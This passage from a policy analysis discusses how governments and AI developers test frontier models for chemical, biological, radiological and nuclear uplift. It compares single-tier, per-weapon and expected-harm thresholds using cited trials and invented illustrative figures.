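Britain's AI Security Institute has tested models together with CAISI, which was then called the US AI Safety Institute. Their published evaluation of o1 covered cybersecurity, biology, and software and AI development. NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, names the security and health agencies that helped the American testers with cybersecurity and biology. Anthropic has also given both institutes access to its systems at various stages of development, as it describes in *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration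 with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). Neither institute's published work on o1 included a nuclear test, but either could have run classified tests that left no public record.

### Results nobody outside can check

When Anthropic published its bioweapon planning trial, outsiders could see how few people took part and how far the score was from the threshold. They could also run a similar trial with other experts. When a model's nuclear knowledge is tested in secret, outsiders have to trust the testers' competence and honesty.

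The testers' own interests could bias their results. The US government wants its national laboratories to work closely with AI companies, as CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs’ AI Partnerships* describes, so officials may prefer not to find a serious problem in a model their own scientists use. During a dispute like the one in 2026, they might instead be tempted to find one. There is no evidence that politics influenced the NNSA's findings, but the public could not tell if it had.

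There is a similar debate about cybersecurity, where an executive order of June 2026 set up classified tests of models' hacking abilities. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with nobody outside to catch mistakes. A column in Semafor acknowledges that the government does not use secret methods to approve medicines, but argues that the science is still young and knowledge of offensive abilities is worth keeping private.

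Secrecy is easier to defend for nuclear weapons, because publishing which of a model's answers were right would confirm them for everyone. But the NNSA could probably publish which models it tested, when, how many experts took part and whether the models added anything important to public sources. Outsiders could then tell whether the testing was recent and thorough, though they still couldn't repeat it.

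Liu also proposes that federally funded research centres, which already have secure facilities and cleared staff, check the government's cyber tests. The nuclear weapons laboratories are such centres, so a laboratory that had not helped design a test of a model's nuclear knowledge could review that test. Its independence would be limited, because the same department funds all the laboratories.

### Developers without a nuclear partner

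Anthropic planned to share its approach through the Frontier Model Forum so that other companies could build similar classifiers with the NNSA. This is most useful to large American developers. Zhang and Henderson point out that informal conversations with officials may work for a handful of big companies, but smaller ones need a clear way to get their models tested.

Developers outside the United States have a harder problem. Britain and France have nuclear weapons and experts who could judge a model's answers, and the United States shares some Restricted Data with Britain under a 1958 agreement. The governments of Germany, Japan and South Korea have no weapon designs to test against. The Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids nuclear-armed members from helping other states to make nuclear weapons, so an ally could not just give them a detailed test. The ally might be able to run the test and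 share a general conclusion.

The US government can test a foreign model without the developer's help once the model is public, but by then it is too late to influence the release. If the developer has published the weights, a classifier on the developer's servers cannot monitor how people use downloaded copies.

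## Can one tier structure cover all four domains coherently?

A developer can put all four types of weapon in one tier even if it cannot test them all equally well. The tier is coherent if every model that reaches it needs the safeguards about equally, whether it does so in nuclear physics, virology or another of the domains. One set of procedures and safeguards can work reasonably well for all four, but it is much harder to find a single test score that does.

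### The case for one tier

A single rule for all four domains is easy to state, and staff who find something worrying shortly before a release don't have to argue about which domain it belongs to. Some researchers also treat the four types of weapon as one kind of risk. Chin's *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), for example, gives them a single profile, in which a competent person deliberately uses a capable model to carry out an attack more efficiently. That description fits all four, but it is too general to show how much the model helps with each.

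Much of the protection is common to all four domains. Securing a model's weights protects its knowledge of every domain, and the same staff can ban accounts and fix jailbreaks, although each domain needs its own filters.

Herzog and colleagues make a similar point about oversight after a conference of more than 100 experts at Asilomar, California, in April 2026. They expect AI to affect nuclear and biological threats differently. In both fields, though, AI companies may notice new abilities first and need weapons experts to judge how dangerous those abilities are. Herzog and colleagues propose a standing forum where the companies and weapons experts would decide together which abilities need limits.

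A single tier would also match the California and New York laws and the European code of practice, which all name the four types of weapon. A company could then use one analysis for its own policy and for regulators.

Uncertainty about whether a novice could get the material is another reason to keep the tier broad. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, propose one threshold for all four types of weapon. A model would cross it if it helped someone plan and carry out an attack substantially more than the internet, scientific papers and manuals do. They concede that a novice's knowledge might be tolerable if the novice had almost no chance of getting the material, but they still set the threshold low because they don't trust estimates of such chances. They cite one study's estimate that accidental laboratory releases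 would cause a global pandemic once every 560 to 13,000 years, which was heavily criticized despite its wide range.

This is a good argument for caution where the evidence is thin. It is weaker for a novice seeking a nuclear weapon, because the difficulty of getting fissile material is one of the better-supported facts in the field, even if nobody can quantify it exactly.

### One trial, four weapons

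The best evidence for keeping neglected weapons in the tier comes from a trial by Amazon staff and outside weapons experts, reported in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026). In the trial, 527 novices wrote attack plans for fictional scenarios covering all four weapon types. Some used a search engine, and others used a model that Amazon had not yet released. A third group used the search engine on the first day and revised their plans with the model on the second. Experts then graded the plans without knowing which had been written with the model.

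Gupta and colleagues fixed their rule in advance. The model had to raise at least one measure of a plan's quality by 10% or more of that measure's range, and the rise had to be statistically significant. These conditions had to hold for both new and revised plans.

Only the radiological plans met the rule, and the biological plans showed the least uplift. In chemistry, the model improved the practical side of revised plans, such as avoiding the police, but not the science. Experts gave the radiological plans made with the model about a 23% chance of delivering the weapon, compared with 11% for the chemical plans and 7% for the biological ones.

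Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic now has a threshold that this radiological result would have crossed. Amazon had one, because its framework applies a single novice threshold to all four types of weapon. Amazon trained the model on examples of the misuse the trial had revealed and updated its content filters. When it repeated the test, the model no longer exceeded the limits.

The result is less solid than the size of the trial suggests. The novices wrote plans but built nothing. Experts gave the radiological plans about a 21% chance of causing the intended 100 or more casualties, which is hard to reconcile with Sandia's estimate that even a large dirty bomb in New York would cause no early deaths from radiation. The two estimates are easier to reconcile if "casualties" includes the injured. The people who revised their plans also had an extra day to think, and no group revised without the model,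 so the extra time may explain some of their improvement. Requiring new plans to improve as well reduces this problem.

The trial also supports the case for separate tiers, because Gupta and colleagues had to change nearly everything except the rule from one weapon to another. Novices needed at least one relevant college course for the chemical, biological and radiological scenarios, but none for the nuclear one. Those three scenarios involved a lone attacker with $7,500. The nuclear scenario involved a smuggler with $75,000, who had to obtain nuclear material and get it across a border but did not have to build a bomb. So "novice uplift" meant help with smuggling in the nuclear scenario and help with making a weapon in the others. Gupta and colleagues conclude that developers must evaluate each domain independently.

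Their rule also doesn't account for how much harm each weapon would do, so an improvement of 10% of the range counts the same whether the weapon would kill ten people or a hundred thousand.

### A worked example

A simple calculation shows how much that matters. Its figures are invented and serve only to compare ways of scoring a model. Suppose 1,000 novices attempt an attack with each type of weapon, and AI helps only with the knowledge step.

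| Invented figures | Biological | Chemical | Radiological | Nuclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of passing the knowledge step without AI | 10% | 60% | 80% | 10% |
| The same chance with AI | 30% | 90% | 95% | 30% |
| Chance of getting the material | 50% | 50% | 30% | 0.01% |
| Chance of delivering the weapon | 20% | 20% | 50% | 50% |
| Successes without AI | 10 | 60 | 120 | 0.005 |
| Successes with AI | 30 | 90 | 142.5 | 0.015 |
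| Added successes | 20 | 30 | 22.5 | 0.01 |
| Deaths per success | 100,000 | 10 | 1 | 100,000 |
| Added deaths | 2,000,000 | 300 | 22.5 | 1,000 |

For the biological weapon, for instance, the number of added successes is

1,000 × (0.3 − 0.1) × 0.5 × 0.2 = 20

AI triples the chance of success for both the biological and the nuclear weapon, so a test based on the ratio gives them the same score. But AI adds 2,000 times as many deaths in the biological case. Unlike the ratio, a test of added harm includes the material and delivery steps.

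Ratios are only one of several possible tests. Anthropic set a ratio of 2.8 for its bioweapon planning trial. Raman and colleagues suggest that a model should count as too dangerous if it raises the chance of success, or a measure of a plan's quality, by at least 25 percentage points at any stage of an attack. For tests that compare novices with experts, they instead suggest a threshold of closing half the gap, as long as that is a rise of at least ten points. The next table applies these tests to the knowledge step in the example, assuming that an expert always passes it.

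| Test and its threshold | Biological | Chemical | Radiological | Nuclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio, at least 2.8 | 3.0 (crosses) | 1.5 | 1.2 | 3.0 (crosses) |
| Rise, at least 25 points | 20 | 30 (crosses) | 15 | 20 |
| Gap to expert closed, at least half | 22% | 75% (crosses) | 75% (crosses) | 22% |

Each test catches a different set of weapons. The help with biological weapons does by far the most harm but crosses only the ratio threshold. Amazon's minimum of 10% of the range would catch all four. Other inputs would change which weapons each test catches, but the tests would still give different results because they measure different things. Developers' policies do not always specify which kind of test applies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of those policies, found that Anthropic's weapons threshold had no quantitative definition.

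The example also shows that a tiny chance of success doesn't by itself justify dropping nuclear weapons. On average, AI adds only a hundredth of a nuclear success, but that means 1,000 added deaths, over three times the chemical figure. The comparison depends on how hard the nuclear material is to get. If a novice's chance of getting it is one in a million instead of one in ten thousand, the nuclear figure falls to 10 added deaths, below the radiological one. The nuclear and chemical figures are equal when the chance is about one in 33,000.

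Nobody knows the real chance of getting the material accurately enough to say which side of that line it falls on. Experts in Amazon's trial gave the nuclear smuggling plans an average 8% chance of success. If that were the real chance, the nuclear figure would be 800,000 added deaths. But the experts were rating plans for a scenario that Gupta and colleagues had written, and nothing in the trafficking records suggests that one novice in twelve could buy enough material for a bomb.

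Biology's lead is much more secure. Even with one biological attempt for every 1,000 chemical ones, AI would add 2,000 deaths through biology and 300 through chemistry. But the lead depends on contagion. If a typical biological attack killed 15 people, AI would add the same number of deaths through each weapon.

### What the example leaves out

AI could change the number of attempts, which the example holds fixed. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) separately estimate how many people would try an attack, how often each would try, how likely each step is to succeed and how much damage a success would do. AI could affect all four. A companion paper, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), distinguishes "efficacy uplift" (a better chance of success) from "volume uplift" (more attacks) and "target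 uplift" (the ability to attack larger or better-defended targets).

The last two could matter most for radiological weapons. If AI also doubled the number of radiological attempts, it would add 165 successes instead of 22.5. If it left the number of attempts unchanged but raised the deaths per success from one to ten, it would add about 1,300 deaths, more than in the nuclear case. Amazon's result makes this kind of uplift more plausible, because its novices were planning for at least 100 casualties.

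Attackers may also switch weapons. Anthropic points out that how much of an attack's damage AI is responsible for depends partly on what the attacker would have done otherwise. Suppose that AI persuades 100 people in the example to attempt a biological attack instead of a chemical one. The switch prevents nine successful chemical attacks and 90 deaths, but causes three successful biological attacks and 300,000 deaths. Testing the model separately on chemistry and biology would not reveal this, because its ability in each field has not changed.

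The steps are not independent either. If a model tripled the nuclear novice's chance of passing the knowledge step and also doubled the chance of getting the material, the added deaths would rise from 1,000 to 2,500. Murray and colleagues try to avoid steps that depend on one another, and warn against dividing an attack too finely. Experts may each imagine a different way of completing a small step, so multiplying their answers can produce an estimate for an attack that nobody could carry out.

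Finally, the example counts only deaths and leaves out economic damage. If the 22.5 added radiological successes each cost as much as the Goiânia clean-up, the total might be around a billion dollars. At Sandia's lower estimate for New York, it would be $540 billion.

### One tier with biology as the proxy

The simplest design is to test biology thoroughly and use the result to set safeguards for all four domains. OpenAI sets its safeguards for chemical weapons this way, which could fail if a model became dangerous in chemistry before biology.

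If the tier had covered all four kinds of weapon, this design would have missed the radiological uplift in Amazon's model, because the model helped least in biology. It would also needlessly restrict a model that was excellent at virology and poor at everything else, blocking questions from chemists and nuclear engineers because of an ability unrelated to their work.

These errors may cause few deaths. In the example, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons together account for less than 0.1% of the added deaths, so a developer that cared only about expected deaths could reasonably spend nearly all its testing budget on biology. But it would then know little about the weapons that terrorists have used most.

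### A threshold for each weapon

With separate thresholds, a developer can respond only where it finds a problem, as Amazon did when it added radiological safeguards. It can also measure success differently for each weapon. Amazon already did this in part when it compared the experts' estimates of success with thresholds based on how often real attempts with each type of weapon had led to attacks.

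This design could miss abilities that aren't specific to one field. Murray and colleagues note that a capability may be harmless alone but dangerous in combination with another. Suppose a model raises a biological novice's chance of passing the knowledge step from only 10% to 15%, but its general skill at planning and deception also raises the chance of getting the material from 50% to 58% and of delivering the weapon from 20% to 25%. A test of biological knowledge would show a rise of five points, which would fall below most thresholds, but the chance of completing all three steps would more than double.

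Among harmless models, a good physics tutor is most at risk of being restricted. It might triple a student's chance of understanding how a nuclear weapon works, and so cross a nuclear threshold based on knowledge, even though the student would still have no way to get plutonium.

More tests also mean more false alarms. If a developer runs one test for each of the four weapon types, and each test has a 5% chance of wrongly flagging a harmless model, there is about a 19% chance of at least one false alarm. Gupta and colleagues corrected for the number of measures they compared, but such a correction makes a real effect easier to miss unless the trial is larger. Their trial already needed hundreds of novices and four to six expert reviews of every plan.

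### Thresholds based on expected harm

A developer could instead set one limit on the added harm it expects from a model and apply it to every weapon. This comes closest to giving the tier the same meaning in all four domains. Murray and colleagues criticize current frameworks for setting thresholds for what a model can do but not for the risk it creates, and for using words such as "significantly" that make a prediction hard to prove wrong. They contrast this with American aviation rules, under which failures that would prevent a safe landing must happen less than once in a billion flight hours.

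GovAI gives an example of such an estimate for biology, covering lone attackers and groups of up to five who try to start an epidemic. In its main scenario, AI raises the share of science and technology graduates who could make a virus from about 1% to 11% and helps attackers plan. GovAI also assumes that those graduates would try twice as often. The yearly chance of an epidemic from such an attack then rises from 0.15% to 1.0%, which adds about 12,000 expected deaths a year if nobody introduces further safeguards.

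GovAI had almost no attacks of this kind to learn from, whereas an aircraft regulator has long records of flights and failures. Its 90% range for expected deaths with AI is 1,200 to 305,000 a year. The eleven subject experts and forecasters who reviewed its risk model gave a median estimate of about 6,000 added deaths. If the limit were 10,000, the AI model would exceed it by GovAI's own estimate but not by the reviewers'.

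The limit would also be hard to set sensibly for every weapon. In the worked example, a limit of 500 added deaths would miss the chemical uplift, even though it causes 30 more attacks. Yet a model that helps with biological weapons would reach the same limit by raising a novice's chance of passing the knowledge step by 0.005 percentage points. An ordinary biology tutor might do that, and a trial the size of Hong and colleagues' could not detect it.

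A developer could avoid restricting the tutor by applying the safeguards only when the rise in ability is large enough to measure, such as Amazon's 10%, and the expected harm reaches a set minimum. If that minimum were 500 added deaths, the biological weapon in the example would qualify and the chemical and radiological ones would not. The nuclear weapon would qualify only if a novice's chance of getting the material were at least one in 20,000. The safeguards would still not cover any danger whose probability the developer had badly underestimated.

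### A nuclear threshold for experts and governments

The last option keeps a novice threshold for biological and chemical weapons but bases the nuclear threshold on help to people who have a realistic chance of getting the material. Anthropic's former threshold for state programmes worked roughly this way, although it covered all four types of weapon. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a model raises one government's chance of getting its first nuclear weapon from 20% to 25%. That adds 0.05 expected successes, five times as many as the same model would add by helping 1,000 novices in the worked example. The harms are not directly comparable, because a government that gets a weapon may never use it.

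It would be more useful to test whether a model could help engineers build, run or hide a plant for making fissile material than whether it could help them design a weapon. Allison and Herzog expect AI to speed up design work quickly, while physics and the amount of material a plant can process set hard limits. A test of weapon design could therefore show a large improvement that brought a government little closer to a weapon.

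Such a test could still restrict a model that a civilian company uses to design reactors or make fuel, since much of the engineering is the same as for weapons. Checking who the users are would help more than blocking the subject. The test would also miss a small group that used AI to steal material or trick someone into selling it, unless the developer's cybersecurity threshold covered that. Radiological weapons would need a separate rule.

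A model that crossed this threshold would also need much stronger protection for its weights, but even that would not stop a government that trained its own model or used one anybody can download.
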